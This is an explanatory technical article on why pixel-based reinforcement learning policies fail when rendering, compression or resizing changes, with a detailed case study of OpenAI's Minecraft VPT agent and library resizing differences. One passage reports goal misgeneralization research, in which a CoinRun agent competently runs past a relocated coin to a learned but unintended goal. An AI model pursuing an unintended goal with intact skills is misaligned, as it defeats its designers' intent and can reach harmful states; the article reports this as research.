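# Why reinforcement learning policies fail when the same scene is rendered or resized differently

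## Policies that act from pixels, and what changes when the renderer changes

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Many of these programs choose each action from a picture of a game or of a robot's surroundings. Such a program can do well on the pictures it trained with and then fail when different software draws, compresses or resizes the same scene, even though the task is the same and a person would notice no difference. Mahajan and Zhang (2023), in *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, call such a change an observation shift and list ordinary causes outside games, such as a camera positioned differently on a car, a sensor upgrade, or a calibration that drifts with wear.

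### One frame of a game

In Minecraft, a block-building game, a player stands in front of a tree and needs a log. The program that runs the game is the simulator. Its state is everything it tracks at that moment, including the position of every block, where the player stands and looks, what the player carries, and how much damage the trunk has taken. The observation is the picture of the scene. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) built OpenAI's Minecraft agent to receive this picture as a grid of 128 by 128 pixels with three colour values each, or 49,152 numbers. An action is a combination of key presses and mouse movement, and the agent chooses one twenty times a second. Getting the log takes sixty attack actions in a row.

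The reward is a number the simulator outputs after an action. Baker and colleagues rewarded their agent for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, starting with a log and giving more for later items. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less. A policy, written π(a|o), is the learned function that turns an observation o into a probability for each possible action a.

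Policies are commonly trained in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy plays, and the training algorithm makes actions more probable when they led to a higher return. In behavioural cloning, the algorithm uses a recording of somebody else playing and adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, in practice by minimising the sum of −log π(a|o) over the recording. Baker and colleagues first cloned the play in about 70,000 hours of online video, using a second network to infer which keys the players had pressed, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Cloning first matters because an agent that presses keys at random in front of the tree has about one chance in 2⁶⁰ of ever getting the log.

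Both methods adjust the policy's responses only to training images, and its responses to any other image are a by-product of those adjustments.

### The renderer as part of the policy

Between the state and those 49,152 numbers lies a chain of processing: drawing the scene, perhaps compressing it as video, shrinking it, scaling the colour values. Write the whole chain, the rendering pipeline, as one function f, so that the observation in state s is f(s). The policy takes pictures as input, but together with f it also fixes how the agent behaves in each state:

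π_f(a|s) = π(a|f(s))

Now suppose another pipeline f′ replaces f and nothing else changes. To use invented numbers, the policy might attack with probability 0.99 when given the old frame of a tree, and 0.90 when given the new frame of the same tree. The simulator receives only actions, not frames, so changing the pipeline affects it exactly as changing the policy would.

Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) prove in *KAGE-Bench* that running the policy π behind a given renderer produces the same sequences of states and actions, with the same probabilities, as running π_f directly on the states. In state s the agent takes action a with probability π_f(a|s), by definition. The reward and next state then depend only on s and a. If both versions start from the same distribution of states, they therefore agree after one step and, by induction, after every later step. The theorem also covers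 renderers with some randomness, in which case π_f averages the policy's response over the frames that the state can produce.

The theorem has conditions, and they are worth knowing before applying it to a real system.

- The renderer must not touch the game. In ordinary Minecraft the world advances twenty times a second while the display draws as fast as it can, typically 60 to 100 times. Baker and colleagues locked the two together, which also avoided frames with chunks of the world missing. If a slow renderer delayed the agent's actions, the timing of the game would change too, and a lower return would no longer be evidence about the pictures.

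- The proof covers policies without memory, which act on the current frame alone. The Minecraft agent also uses earlier frames. For such a policy the action depends on the whole sequence f(s₁), …, f(sₜ), and the same argument works if π_f depends on the sequence of states. One odd frame can then affect actions well after it has gone from the screen.

The new pipeline may also destroy information. If f′ turned two different states into the same frame, no policy could tell them apart from that frame, and a lower return might be unavoidable. Mahajan and Zhang rule this out by assuming that each frame belongs to exactly one state, whichever renderer drew it. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show a case where information is lost. They set randomly chosen pixel values to zero in a maze game and in Pong,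 and most of the lost return could not have been recovered by choosing better actions from the network's damaged summary of the frame. Strictly speaking, Minecraft breaks the assumption with any renderer, since a frame leaves out whatever is behind the player. The practical question is whether f′ hides something relevant that f showed. If a person can still play from the new frames, that is decent evidence that it does not.

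With J(π, f) for the expected return of policy π when its frames come from f, the performance gap is

J(π, f) − J(π, f′)

By the theorem, this gap equals the difference in return between two policies, π_f and π_f′, in one unchanged game. The gap is useful, but it means little without the return on the original frames beside it. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a policy acting at random has a gap of about zero, because it does equally badly everywhere. Cherepanov and colleagues add that return can obscure what went wrong, since an agent rewarded for partial progress may collect a fair amount of return without ever finishing the task. They therefore also record the distance covered and whether the agent reached the end.

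### Other changes that lower the return

An agent can fail in a new setting for reasons unrelated to rendering. The table shows what each kind of change would mean for the player at the tree.

| Change | What differs | At the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Observation shift | Only the frame | The same trunk reaches the policy through another resizing routine |
| Changed dynamics | What an action does | The log takes ninety attacks instead of sixty |
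| Unseen level | Which states occur | The tree stands in a newly generated forest |
| Changed goal | What earns reward | Flowers now count and logs do not |

Experiments often mix changes in layout with changes in appearance. In Procgen, a widely used set of small video games, the standard procedure is to train on 200 generated levels and test on the generator's full range of levels. New levels bring both new layouts and new artwork, so a drop in return cannot be attributed to either one alone. Kirk and colleagues reviewed 55 test environments and found that only ten vary just the observation. Most studies also don't explicitly distinguish state from observation, according to *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, a 2022 survey.

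It can be hard to tell from the screen whether the rendering or the state of the game has changed. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a test on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player earns reward by tracing the line segments of a grid. When a trained agent started in its usual position with one segment already filled in, its reward fell by an order of magnitude. The filled segment barely changes the picture, but it puts the game in a state the agent could never have met in training, so the result should not be counted as evidence about renderers.

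*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes a policy that acts incompetently in new conditions from one that competently pursues an unintended goal. The standard example of the second is an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the far right of the level. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles and enemies, but it ran past the coin to the right-hand end. They classed an agent that died or got stuck as having lost its competence, and one that missed the coin but reached the end as having pursued the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that pursuing the wrong goal may be more dangerous, since a capable agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one risks only accidents.

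A new renderer could in principle cause either kind of failure, because nothing in the formula for π_f restricts how π_f′ behaves. In a related maze experiment, an agent that had learned to fetch a yellow gem was offered a yellow star and a red gem, and it nearly always went to the star. A pipeline that altered colours could plausibly send such an agent to the wrong object with its skills intact. A different resizing routine suggests no obvious wrong goal, so it seems more likely to cause fumbled menus and interrupted chopping. The return is low in both cases, so somebody has to watch the episodes to tell which failure occurred. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) applies its label only if the model still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires.

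### What "visually identical" can mean

People who report this kind of failure tend to say that the two sets of frames are visually identical, which can mean any of four things.

The strictest claim is that the files, or better, the arrays of numbers, are identical. If f(s) and f′(s) are identical for every state s, then π_f and π_f′ are the same policy and the performance gap is zero. None of the weaker claims guarantees this. The arrays must be compared at the policy's input, because two identical screenshots can still go through different resizing code before they reach the policy.

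A weaker claim is that the pixel difference is small. The usual measures are the L∞ distance, which is the largest change in any single number, and the L2 distance, which is the square root of the summed squared changes. They can disagree badly. If all 49,152 numbers of a Minecraft frame rise by 1, on a scale from 0 to 255, the L∞ distance is 1 and the L2 distance is about 222, but hardly anyone would notice the change in brightness. If one colour value of one pixel changes by 222, both distances are 222 and the change is a visible dot. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) observes that a slight rotation or translation produces a large distance even though it is almost invisible to people. In the behavioural study *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), no distance of this family fitted human perception.

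Somebody may instead report a high similarity score. These scores are designed to improve on raw pixel differences by comparing either local structure (SSIM is the best known) or the internal responses of a trained network (LPIPS). They are less reliable when the differences are small, which is the case that matters here. Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression*, note that existing scores tend to saturate for high-quality images, which makes them insensitive to subtle differences that people can still perceive. Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2026), in *JPEG AIC2026*, ran 36 quality measures on 9,618 compressed versions of 70 images and found that the measures disagreed more as the differences became finer. That work used large images, mostly photographs, so it doesn't establish how well any of these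 scores suits a 128 by 128 game frame.

The remaining claim, that people cannot tell the frames apart, can be made precise using the just noticeable difference, which is the amount of distortion that a randomly chosen observer detects with a probability of 50%. Mohammadi and colleagues stress that it depends on the display, the viewing distance, the lighting in the room and the method of comparison. In the flicker test, a demanding method, the observer sees the original image next to one that alternates between the original and the altered version, often about eight times a second, and has to say which is not flickering. This can reveal differences that people miss when the images are simply shown side by side, so calling frames "indistinguishable" is incomplete without naming the test.

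Researchers rarely test whether people can tell the two renderings apart. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that most research on adversarial perturbations, which are small input changes computed to make a network err, also assumes without testing that people cannot distinguish the images. That assumption can be wrong. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected more than 30,000 ratings of images altered by attacks whose inventors had called the changes imperceptible, and people easily distinguished the altered images from authentic ones.

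Developers often judge by eye whether two frames look the same, partly because a proper study takes more work. A study needs participants, controlled viewing conditions and statistics, while a developer with a broken agent already has both frames open on a monitor. An informal comparison is also usually enough to establish what the developer wants to show, that the task has not become harder for a person. Measuring how much the two pixel arrays differ is a separate task that requires only subtracting one from the other.

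## How two pipelines produce different pixels from the same scene

Two pipelines usually produce frames with some different pixel values, even when both start from the same game state. Differences can arise at every stage between the scene and the network, and they range from a single step on the 0 to 255 colour scale to the whole scale. Researchers have best measured the differences that come from resizing.

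### Drawing, compressing and cropping

The simulator represents the scene as textured triangles, and a renderer computes a colour for each pixel. A graphics card and a software renderer may do this with different precision. OpenGL, the graphics standard that Minecraft's Java edition has long used, does not require every implementation to produce the same pixels. On a flat surface, the two results typically differ by one or two colour levels. At the outline of an object, a triangle may cover a pixel in one result but not in the other, and that pixel then differs by the full contrast between the object and its background.

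Edge smoothing also changes outlines. The renderer blends the colours at several points inside each pixel, instead of using only the colour of the surface that covers the pixel's centre. A pixel half covered by a white block on a black background has a value of about 128 with smoothing and either 0 or 255 without it.

The result of blending pixels depends on how a pipeline handles gamma, the curve that relates stored colour values to light. On a standard screen, a pixel with value 128 emits about 22% as much light as one with value 255. Averaging the stored values of a black and a white pixel gives 128, while averaging their light and converting back gives 188. Any stage that mixes pixels, including edge smoothing and resizing, can use either method. A game's brightness setting changes nearly every pixel at once.

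Compression comes next if the frame passes through an image file or a video. JPEG separates brightness from colour, usually keeps the colour at lower resolution, cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds the frequency components of each block. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) point out that JPEG loses information even at quality 100. They compressed photographs of faces, 256 pixels wide, at qualities of 75, 90 and 100, and describe the results as perceptually indistinguishable from the originals. The peak signal-to-noise ratio was at least 39 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square difference of about 3 levels or less.

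Decoders can also produce different pixels from the same file. The JPEG standard does not require decoders to give identical output, as *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) notes. *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?* (2018) found that TensorFlow used either a fast or an accurate decoding method depending on the system, and that libraries differed in how they converted the decoded colours to red, green and blue. Many video files store brightness on a scale from 16 to 235, and software that doesn't rescale it to 0 to 255 leaves black at 16 and white at 235.

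Cropping moves or rescales the whole scene. Image classifiers often receive only the central 87.5% of a picture's width and height. If a pipeline resizes the full picture without that crop, every object appears an eighth smaller to the network. A crop that is off by one pixel is much harder to notice, but it changes the pixel values along every sharp edge.

### Why shrinking creates false patterns

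An image is a grid of pixels, and the finest stripes it can hold alternate from one pixel to the next. Shrinking the image replaces the grid with a coarser one, and detail too fine for the new grid can turn into a false pattern, which is called aliasing. For example, if a row of stripes repeats two black pixels followed by two white ones, keeping every third pixel gives black, white, white, black, and then the sequence repeats. The small image still has stripes, but each repeat covers 12 pixels of the original instead of 4. In a game, fences, leaves and distant block edges are all likely to cause aliasing, and the false pattern shifts as the player turns.

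The remedy is to average neighbouring pixels before discarding any, which replaces detail too fine for the new grid with its mean. The textbook chapter *Resampling* shows what can happen without averaging, using a large image that contains a sparse lattice of faint dots. Keeping only the pixels on that lattice produces a small image of something else entirely. Averaging in the discarded pixels would have blended the dots into their surroundings. The image-scaling attack relies on skipping this step.

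### The resizing formulas

Let r be the shrink factor along one axis, meaning the input size divided by the output size. To compute output pixel n, counting from zero, the resizer first needs the matching position x in the input. The half-pixel rule treats pixels as little squares and matches their centres:

x = (n + ½) · r − ½

Resizing software uses different rules to choose where to sample the input, which produces slightly displaced copies of the same picture. One rule aligns the input and output images by their edges. The centre of output pixel n is n + ½ output pixels from the edge, or (n + ½)r input pixels, where r is the number of input pixels per output pixel. Subtracting ½ gives the sampling position x = (n + ½)r − ½, in coordinates where whole numbers mark pixel centres. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (Shocher, 2026) gives a more general version for output sizes that need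 rounding. Some software uses x = n · r, which shifts the sampling positions by (r − 1)/2 input pixels. Another convention aligns the centres of the corner pixels.

The position x usually falls between pixels, so the resizer takes a weighted average of the input values I[m]:

out[n] = Σ k(x − m) · I[m] / Σ k(x − m)

The sums run over the input pixels m, and the kernel function k sets each pixel's weight by its distance d from x. The resizer applies the formula along the rows and then along the columns. The methods differ mainly in k.

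- Nearest-neighbour copies the closest input pixel. Its kernel is 1 for |d| < ½ and 0 elsewhere.

- Bilinear uses k(d) = 1 − |d| for |d| < 1 and 0 elsewhere. At x = 1.3 it gives 0.7 · I[1] + 0.3 · I[2]. On two axes this makes a weighted mean of four pixels.

- Bicubic uses four pixels per axis, or sixteen in all, with a coefficient a that software authors can choose. For |d| ≤ 1 the kernel is (a + 2)|d|³ − (a + 3)|d|² + 1. For 1 < |d| < 2 it is a|d|³ − 5a|d|² + 8a|d| − 4a, and beyond that it is 0. With a negative a, the outer pixels get negative weights, which sharpen the image and can push values below 0 or above 255.

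- Area averaging takes the stretch of input from n · r to (n + 1) · r and averages every pixel in it, counting a partly covered pixel by the covered fraction.

These bilinear and bicubic kernels suit enlargement, where the needed value lies between a few known ones. For shrinking, the standard remedy replaces k(d) with k(d/r), which widens the kernel in proportion to the shrink factor r. If an image shrinks by a factor of 8 on each axis, each output pixel covers 64 input pixels, but fixed-width bilinear uses only four of them. When Parmar and colleagues shrank a drawing of a circle by this factor, the fixed-width versions looked much like the nearest-neighbour one.

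### Why functions with the same name disagree

Whether the kernel widens is the most important difference between image libraries, and the name of the method doesn't reveal it.

| Function | "Bilinear" when shrinking |
|---|---|
| OpenCV, resize | Fixed width |
| Pillow, resize | Widens |
| PyTorch, interpolate | Fixed width unless the user turns antialiasing on |
| TensorFlow 2, image.resize | Fixed width unless the user turns antialiasing on |
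| NVIDIA DALI, resize | Widens unless the user turns antialiasing off |

Two pipelines that both use bilinear resizing can produce different pixels because libraries, and versions of the same library, differ in whether they antialias when shrinking an image. Pillow's documentation says its bilinear filter uses all input pixels that may contribute to an output pixel, but according to its release notes, versions before 2.7.0 used a fixed 2 by 2 block. PyTorch leaves antialiasing off by default, and its documentation says that turning it on, with corners unaligned, matches Pillow's result when shrinking. Parmar and colleagues report that TensorFlow also leaves antialiasing off by default. NVIDIA's *Interpolation methods* warns that DALI, its data-loading library, now antialiases by default in linear interpolation, so upgrading the library could change the pixels without anyone editing the code.

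Shocher's audit of library versions found that OpenCV's bicubic kernel also keeps its width, while its area mode averages over pixel areas. OpenCV recommends area mode for shrinking and describes it as behaving like nearest-neighbour when enlarging, according to the documentation reproduced in docs.rs' *InterpolationFlags*. Reinforcement learning code often uses this mode. For example, the standard resizing wrapper in an older release of Gymnasium, a widely used toolkit of training environments, calls it. Pillow's nearest equivalent, the box filter, counts each pixel either fully or not at all, so it matches area mode for whole-number shrink factors but not in general.

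Parmar and colleagues measured how much the width matters by shrinking photographs of faces from 1,024 to 299 pixels and comparing each result with Pillow's bicubic. Pillow's bilinear had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 45.7 decibels, which is a typical difference of about 1.3 levels. The bilinear functions of PyTorch and TensorFlow, with default settings, reached only 37.7 decibels, or about 3.3 levels, and plain nearest-neighbour reached 35.2 decibels. Pillow's bilinear was therefore closer to Pillow's bicubic than to the bilinear functions of the other two libraries.

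The cubic coefficient matters less. OpenCV uses a = −0.75 and Pillow uses −0.5, so at a position midway between two pixels, each of those pixels gets a weight of about 0.594 in OpenCV and 0.563 in Pillow. The kernel formula implies that this difference can change a result along one axis by at most about 6% of the local contrast. Stept, in *Super-Resolution Research, Part 7*, compared the two libraries' bicubic functions on a picture of a baboon shrunk to 100 by 100 pixels and found only 21 decibels of agreement, a typical difference of about 23 levels. The kernel's width is a more plausible main cause than the coefficients, which Stept blames, because a baboon's fur is fine detail that aliases.

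Libraries also disagree on nearest-neighbour resizing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, shrank a synthetic pattern from 6 by 6 to 3 by 3 pixels. Pillow returned a completely black image and OpenCV a completely white one. Different position rules can produce this result. The half-pixel rule selects columns 1, 3 and 5, while rounding n · r down selects columns 0, 2 and 4.

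According to PyTorch's documentation, its "nearest" mode matches OpenCV's buggy nearest-neighbor interpolation. The developers kept this mode because correcting it would have had a large impact on models people had already trained, as they explained in *Added nearest-exact interpolation mode (#64501)*. They added a second mode, "nearest-exact", which matches Pillow.

Most of the remaining differences come from edges and rounding. Near the border, the kernel extends past the image. Pillow drops the missing pixels and rescales the other weights, while OpenCV repeats the border pixel, so the outermost rows and columns can differ. Bicubic interpolation can also produce values outside the valid range, which PyTorch clips automatically for 8-bit images but not for some other number formats. Stept also found that Pillow's bicubic resize gave different arrays for the same picture when it worked in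 8-bit rather than floating-point numbers.

A developer describes running into several of these differences at once in the OpenCV forum post *Anti-aliased downscaling in opencv for ML preprocessing, is it possible?* The scores of a model with a 112 by 112 pixel input changed markedly between a PyTorch pipeline and an OpenCV one because of the resizing step. Turning off antialiasing in the PyTorch pipeline brought the two closer, but the pixels still weren't identical. The developer's models with larger inputs showed much smaller differences. That fits the formulas, since a smaller input means a larger shrink factor, so a fixed-width kernel skips more pixels.

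### What the resizing method does to image classifiers

*SysNoise* (2023) tested this directly by training copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Each copy was trained with one resizing function and tested with six. The table gives the percentage of pictures that three of the copies classified correctly.

| Trained with | Pillow bilinear | Pillow bicubic | Pillow nearest | OpenCV bilinear | OpenCV bicubic | OpenCV nearest |
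|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6 | 76.5 | 72.2 | 75.3 | 74.1 | 72.1 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.8 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 76.7 | 76.4 | 75.2 |
| OpenCV nearest | 74.8 | 75.5 | 76.3 | 76.1 | 76.2 | 76.1 |

Each row shows one fixed network, so luck in training can't explain the differences within a row. The network trained with Pillow's bilinear function lost almost nothing with Pillow's bicubic and 1.2 percentage points with OpenCV's bilinear. Again, the kernel's width mattered more than the function's name. The losses also depended on the direction of the switch. The network trained with Pillow's bilinear lost more than 4 points with nearest-neighbour, while the one trained with OpenCV's nearest-neighbour lost at most 1.3 with any function. Perhaps training on jagged images prepares a network for smooth ones better than the reverse, but the experiment didn't test this.

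The drop in performance varied widely with the network and the task. The worst of 11 resizing functions lowered accuracy by 1.7 points for a ResNet-50, 0.7 for a large vision transformer, and 9.3 for MCUNet, a tiny network for microcontrollers. Object detectors lost up to 3.2 points of average precision, while networks that label every pixel of a street scene lost less than 0.1 points. Changing the JPEG decoder lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by about 1 point.

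Wang and colleagues tested 13 networks that, according to their paper, had trained on images decoded by Pillow and resized with its bilinear function. Every network scored higher with OpenCV's bilinear function than with Pillow's. Their ResNet-50 went from 77.4% to 78.0%, and its best score, 78.1%, came with DALI. DALI had probably prepared the training images. *SysNoise* lists four MobileNetV2 networks whose accuracies match Wang and colleagues' DALI scores to two decimal places, and it names DALI as the training library. If so, this is another case of networks doing best on the pipeline they trained with, and it shows how easily people lose track of which pipeline that was.

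Using the same resampling method for training and testing does not always give the highest accuracy. In *Increasing the Accuracy of a Neural Network Using Frequency Selective Mesh-to-Grid Resampling*, Spruck, Heimann and Kaup (2022) trained four networks with each of three methods and tested every combination. On a set of flower pictures, a ResNet-50 trained with bilinear images scored 72.8% on bilinear test images and 75.0% on images from the paper's new method, which rebuilds the picture from a frequency model. That gain is only three of the 136 test pictures. On Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, the mismatch had a larger effect, and it lowered accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained with bicubic images fell from 90.6% to 79.2% when the new method prepared the test images, a drop of about 58 of the 510 test pictures.

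The number of resizing steps can matter even when the resizing function stays the same. Shocher shrank 50 photographs from 2,047 to 255 pixels, either directly or in five steps, and checked whether a smaller ResNet gave both versions the same top answer. The answer changed for 20.7% of the crops with OpenCV's area mode and 16.7% with Pillow's bilinear filter, but only 2.0% with Pillow's Lanczos, a wider and sharper filter. Random noise of equal size changed at least as many answers, so the resizing differences were not especially harmful. Shocher didn't check which answers were correct, so these percentages don't measure lost accuracy.

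### The last steps, and what a person could see

After resizing, the software usually rounds each value to a whole number from 0 to 255. Rounding to the nearest whole number changes a value by at most half a level, and dropping the fraction changes it by less than one. Parmar and colleagues found that this step barely affected their network-based measure of how similar two sets of images are.

The remaining steps rearrange and rescale the numbers. OpenCV normally loads colours in the order blue, green, red, whereas Pillow uses red, green, blue. If a pipeline mixes up the two orders, pure red arrives as pure blue, a difference of 255 levels in two of the three values, while grey pixels don't change. The software then converts the whole numbers to the range the network was trained on. Some networks take values from 0 to 1. For many ImageNet classifiers, the software also subtracts a mean and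 divides by a standard deviation, which for red are 0.485 and 0.229. The red value of a white pixel may therefore enter the network as 255, 1, or about 2.25.

A person comparing enlarged frames could see many of the differences described above. Outlines look jagged without edge smoothing, and aliasing breaks up thin lines. In the faces that Parmar and colleagues shrank with fixed-width kernels, the hair and glasses look noisier. A changed brightness setting or a one-pixel shift should be easy to see when the two frames alternate in the same spot on the screen. At normal size, a frame of 128 by 128 pixels is little more than a thumbnail on a modern monitor, and a viewer could overlook nearly all of these differences.

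Other differences are too small to see in ordinary viewing. These include one-level differences in pixel values between decoders or graphics cards, differences in the last digit of a rounded average, and probably the difference between Pillow's bilinear and bicubic results on a smooth photograph.

Errors in channel order and scaling can also go unnoticed because they happen after the point where people look. The game window shows the frame before either step. Many plotting tools draw an array of values from 0 to 1 exactly as they draw one from 0 to 255, so the picture on the monitor can look right even when every number entering the network is wrong by a factor of 255.

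## The Minecraft case: shrinking a 640 by 360 frame to 128 by 128

OpenAI released VPT in June 2022. It was the first program to craft diamond tools in Minecraft, which takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes, and OpenAI reported that it made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports that the released agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2% of episodes, obtained diamonds in 20%, and made an iron pickaxe in about 80%. Outsiders can therefore roughly reproduce OpenAI's result and use it as a baseline when they change the image processing.

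Few outsiders could afford to train VPT again, since the cloning stage alone took Baker and colleagues about nine days on 720 graphics processors. Most people download the weights, the numbers the network learned, and write or borrow the code around them. For example, *MC-EvoBench* (2026), a test suite for Minecraft agents, includes an adapter that loads VPT's network specification from the released model file and supplies the raw observations. A specification can fix the size of the image a network takes without determining how a program should shrink a larger image to that size.

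### Where the frames came from

VPT's frames came from three sources, and each had its own pipeline.

| Source | Size before the final shrink | Brightness setting | Saved as video | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online videos | Varied | Varied | Yes | Cloning the main policy |
| Paid players ("contractors") | 640 by 360 | 0 | Yes | Training the network that infers key presses; cloning a house-building version |
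| Live environment | 640 by 360 | 2 | No | Reinforcement learning and tests in the game |

Baker and colleagues took care to make the contractors' recordings resemble the live environment. They built both on the same game engine, used the same field of view and interface scale, and prevented the contractors from changing the graphics settings. Because the operating system draws the mouse pointer over the game on a player's computer, they also made the environment draw one whenever a menu was open.

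The recorder and the environment kept different brightness settings. The recorder used 0, Minecraft's default, and the environment used 2, which is very common in online videos. The brighter setting probably suited the main policy, which had learned from online videos. It suited the house-building version less well, because that policy had learned from the darker recordings. The network that inferred key presses also learned from the dark recordings before labelling the online videos, though the random changes to brightness and colour during its training may have been wide enough to cover the difference.

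The recordings also went through an extra shrink, to 640 by 360. The paper gives the recorder's window as 1280 by 760 pixels, while the notes that Baker and colleagues released with the code give it as 720p, which normally means 1280 by 720. A height of 720 is more plausible because it keeps the picture's proportions, and it would make this step fairly harmless. When an image shrinks to exactly half its width and height, bilinear interpolation samples midway between pixels, so it returns the mean of each 2 by 2 block, just as area averaging does. With a height of 760, the two methods would differ slightly and everything in the recordings would be about 5% too short.

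Baker and colleagues report some indirect evidence on whether these differences mattered. As the main policy trained on online videos, its prediction error on the contractors' recordings began to rise after seven passes through the data. They suggest that the contractors may have played differently, or that the recordings may have looked different in a way that affected the network, but they didn't separate the two explanations. The number of items the agent collected in the live game did not fall notably over the same period.

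The policy also worked in the live game after training only on video. It chopped trees, swam and hunted animals, and it made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, against 5.44 for the contractors. So the change from compressed video to live frames didn't stop it from playing. The images could still account for some of the gap between its play and human play, but the experiment couldn't show how much.

### Which pixels reach the policy

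The last step shrinks each frame from 640 by 360 pixels (230,400 in total) to 128 by 128 (16,384). To save computation, Baker and colleagues chose the smallest size at which they found elements of the game's menus were still discernible. The width shrinks by a factor of 5 and the height by only 2.8125, so a square block face becomes a tall rectangle.

In describing the agent's input, the paper calls this step downsampling but doesn't name the method. This section compares OpenCV's bilinear interpolation and area averaging, because Minecraft and reinforcement learning toolkits use both.

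Start with the columns. Under the half-pixel rule, output column i samples the input at

x = (i + ½) · 5 − ½ = 5i + 2

Bilinear interpolation normally mixes the two nearest columns, but here the horizontal sampling position is always a whole number, so one column gets all the weight. Across the width of the frame, the result is the same as nearest-neighbour sampling. The output uses input columns 2, 7, 12, 17 and so on, and ignores the four columns between each pair.

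The rows work differently. Output row j samples the input at

y = (j + ½) · 2.8125 − ½ = 2.8125j + 0.90625

This is never a whole number, so each output row mixes two input rows. The first output row takes 9% of its value from row 0 and 91% from row 1. The second takes 28% from row 3 and 72% from row 4. In total, 104 of the 360 input rows, including row 2, contribute nothing.

OpenCV's bilinear method reads 128 columns and 256 rows, or 32,768 pixels, which is about 14% of the frame. Changing the colours of the other 86% would not change the policy's input.

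Area averaging reads everything. Each output pixel covers 5 columns and 2.8125 rows, or about 14 input pixels.

### A line one pixel wide

Suppose the frame is black except for a vertical white line, one pixel wide. If the line is in column 12, OpenCV's bilinear method samples it directly, and output column 2 is 255. If the line is in column 13, the method does not sample it, and the whole output is black. With area averaging, output column 2 is 51 in both cases, because one of the five columns averaged is white and 255 / 5 = 51.

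The table shows the value of output column 2, which covers input columns 10 to 14, as the camera turns and the line moves across the frame one pixel at a time. It includes Pillow's bilinear function, which widens its kernel when shrinking an image.

| Line in input column | OpenCV bilinear | Area averaging | Pillow bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 51 | 31 |
| 11 | 0 | 51 | 41 |
| 12 | 255 | 51 | 51 |
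| 13 | 0 | 51 | 41 |
| 14 | 0 | 51 | 31 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

With OpenCV's bilinear method, the line appears at only one position in five. With area averaging, it is always visible but faint, and it moves to the next output column at input column 15. With Pillow's bilinear method, it fades gradually from one output column into the next. Although both methods are called "bilinear", the OpenCV and Pillow results differ by 204 levels at input column 12.

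Edges behave differently from lines. When a white block fills the right side of a black frame and its left edge moves one pixel at a time, area averaging changes the output pixel at the edge by 51 levels with every move. OpenCV's bilinear method leaves the output unchanged for four moves, then changes a pixel by 255 on the fifth. The averaged frame therefore shows the edge's position to within one input pixel, while the bilinear frame shows it only to within five.

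The agent's movements are large enough to cause this flicker. Its smallest mouse movement turns the view by about 0.6 degrees. Minecraft measures its 70-degree field of view vertically, so this turn shifts the image at the middle of a 640 by 360 frame by nearly three pixels. If a thin vertical line was on a sampled column before the turn, it would be off that column afterwards.

Horizontal lines flicker less under the bilinear method because it uses most of the rows. A white line one pixel high produces an output pixel value of 231 in row 1, 0 in row 2, and 72 in row 3. Area averaging produces 91 for a line in row 1 or row 3, and splits a line in row 2 between two output rows, with values of 74 and 17.

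Real frames are less extreme than white lines on black. Both methods return the same colour in a flat area such as clear sky, and nearly the same colours on the face of a nearby block, where each square of the block's texture covers many pixels. They differ most on fine speckle. If neighbouring pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of 20 levels, the bilinear output has a standard deviation of about 16 levels and the averaged output about 5. Distant leaves and grass are closest to this, although the game smooths distant textures, which reduces the difference.

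Jucys and colleagues computed saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel affects a network's output, and found that when a tree was far away, VPT seemed to rely more on its foliage than on its trunk. They acknowledge that saliency maps have well-known problems. But if the result holds, VPT finds its first log by relying on foliage, where the two resizing methods give different results.

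Menus are the other likely source of problems. The outline of an inventory slot or a stroke in the number beside an item can be only a pixel or two wide in the 640 by 360 frame. Because a menu stays in a fixed place on the screen, the bilinear method drops the same strokes every time the menu opens, and a network could learn to recognise an icon from whatever remains. Area averaging would bring back the missing strokes in grey and dim the others, changing the icon the network had learned, even though a person would probably think the menu looked better.

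### How the wrong method gets in, and what developers report

A developer can switch resizing methods without meaning to. If they put Gymnasium's area-averaging wrapper between Minecraft and a policy trained on OpenCV's bilinear frames, the policy will receive a pixel value of 51 where its training frames had 255 or 0. TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, has a similar function that uses bilinear interpolation by default, according to PyTorch's *Resize*. A developer can't tell from the name "bilinear" alone whether the kernel widens.

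CraftJarvis' *General Information* contains the most direct warning from developers of Minecraft agents. It is part of the documentation for MineStudio, a software package whose action format follows VPT's. MineStudio normally draws the game at 640 by 360 and shrinks it with OpenCV's bilinear method. Its developers write that they found it very important to use the same interpolation method in training and afterwards, and that a mismatch may lead to poor performance. They don't say which agent they tested, which methods they swapped or how much worse it played.

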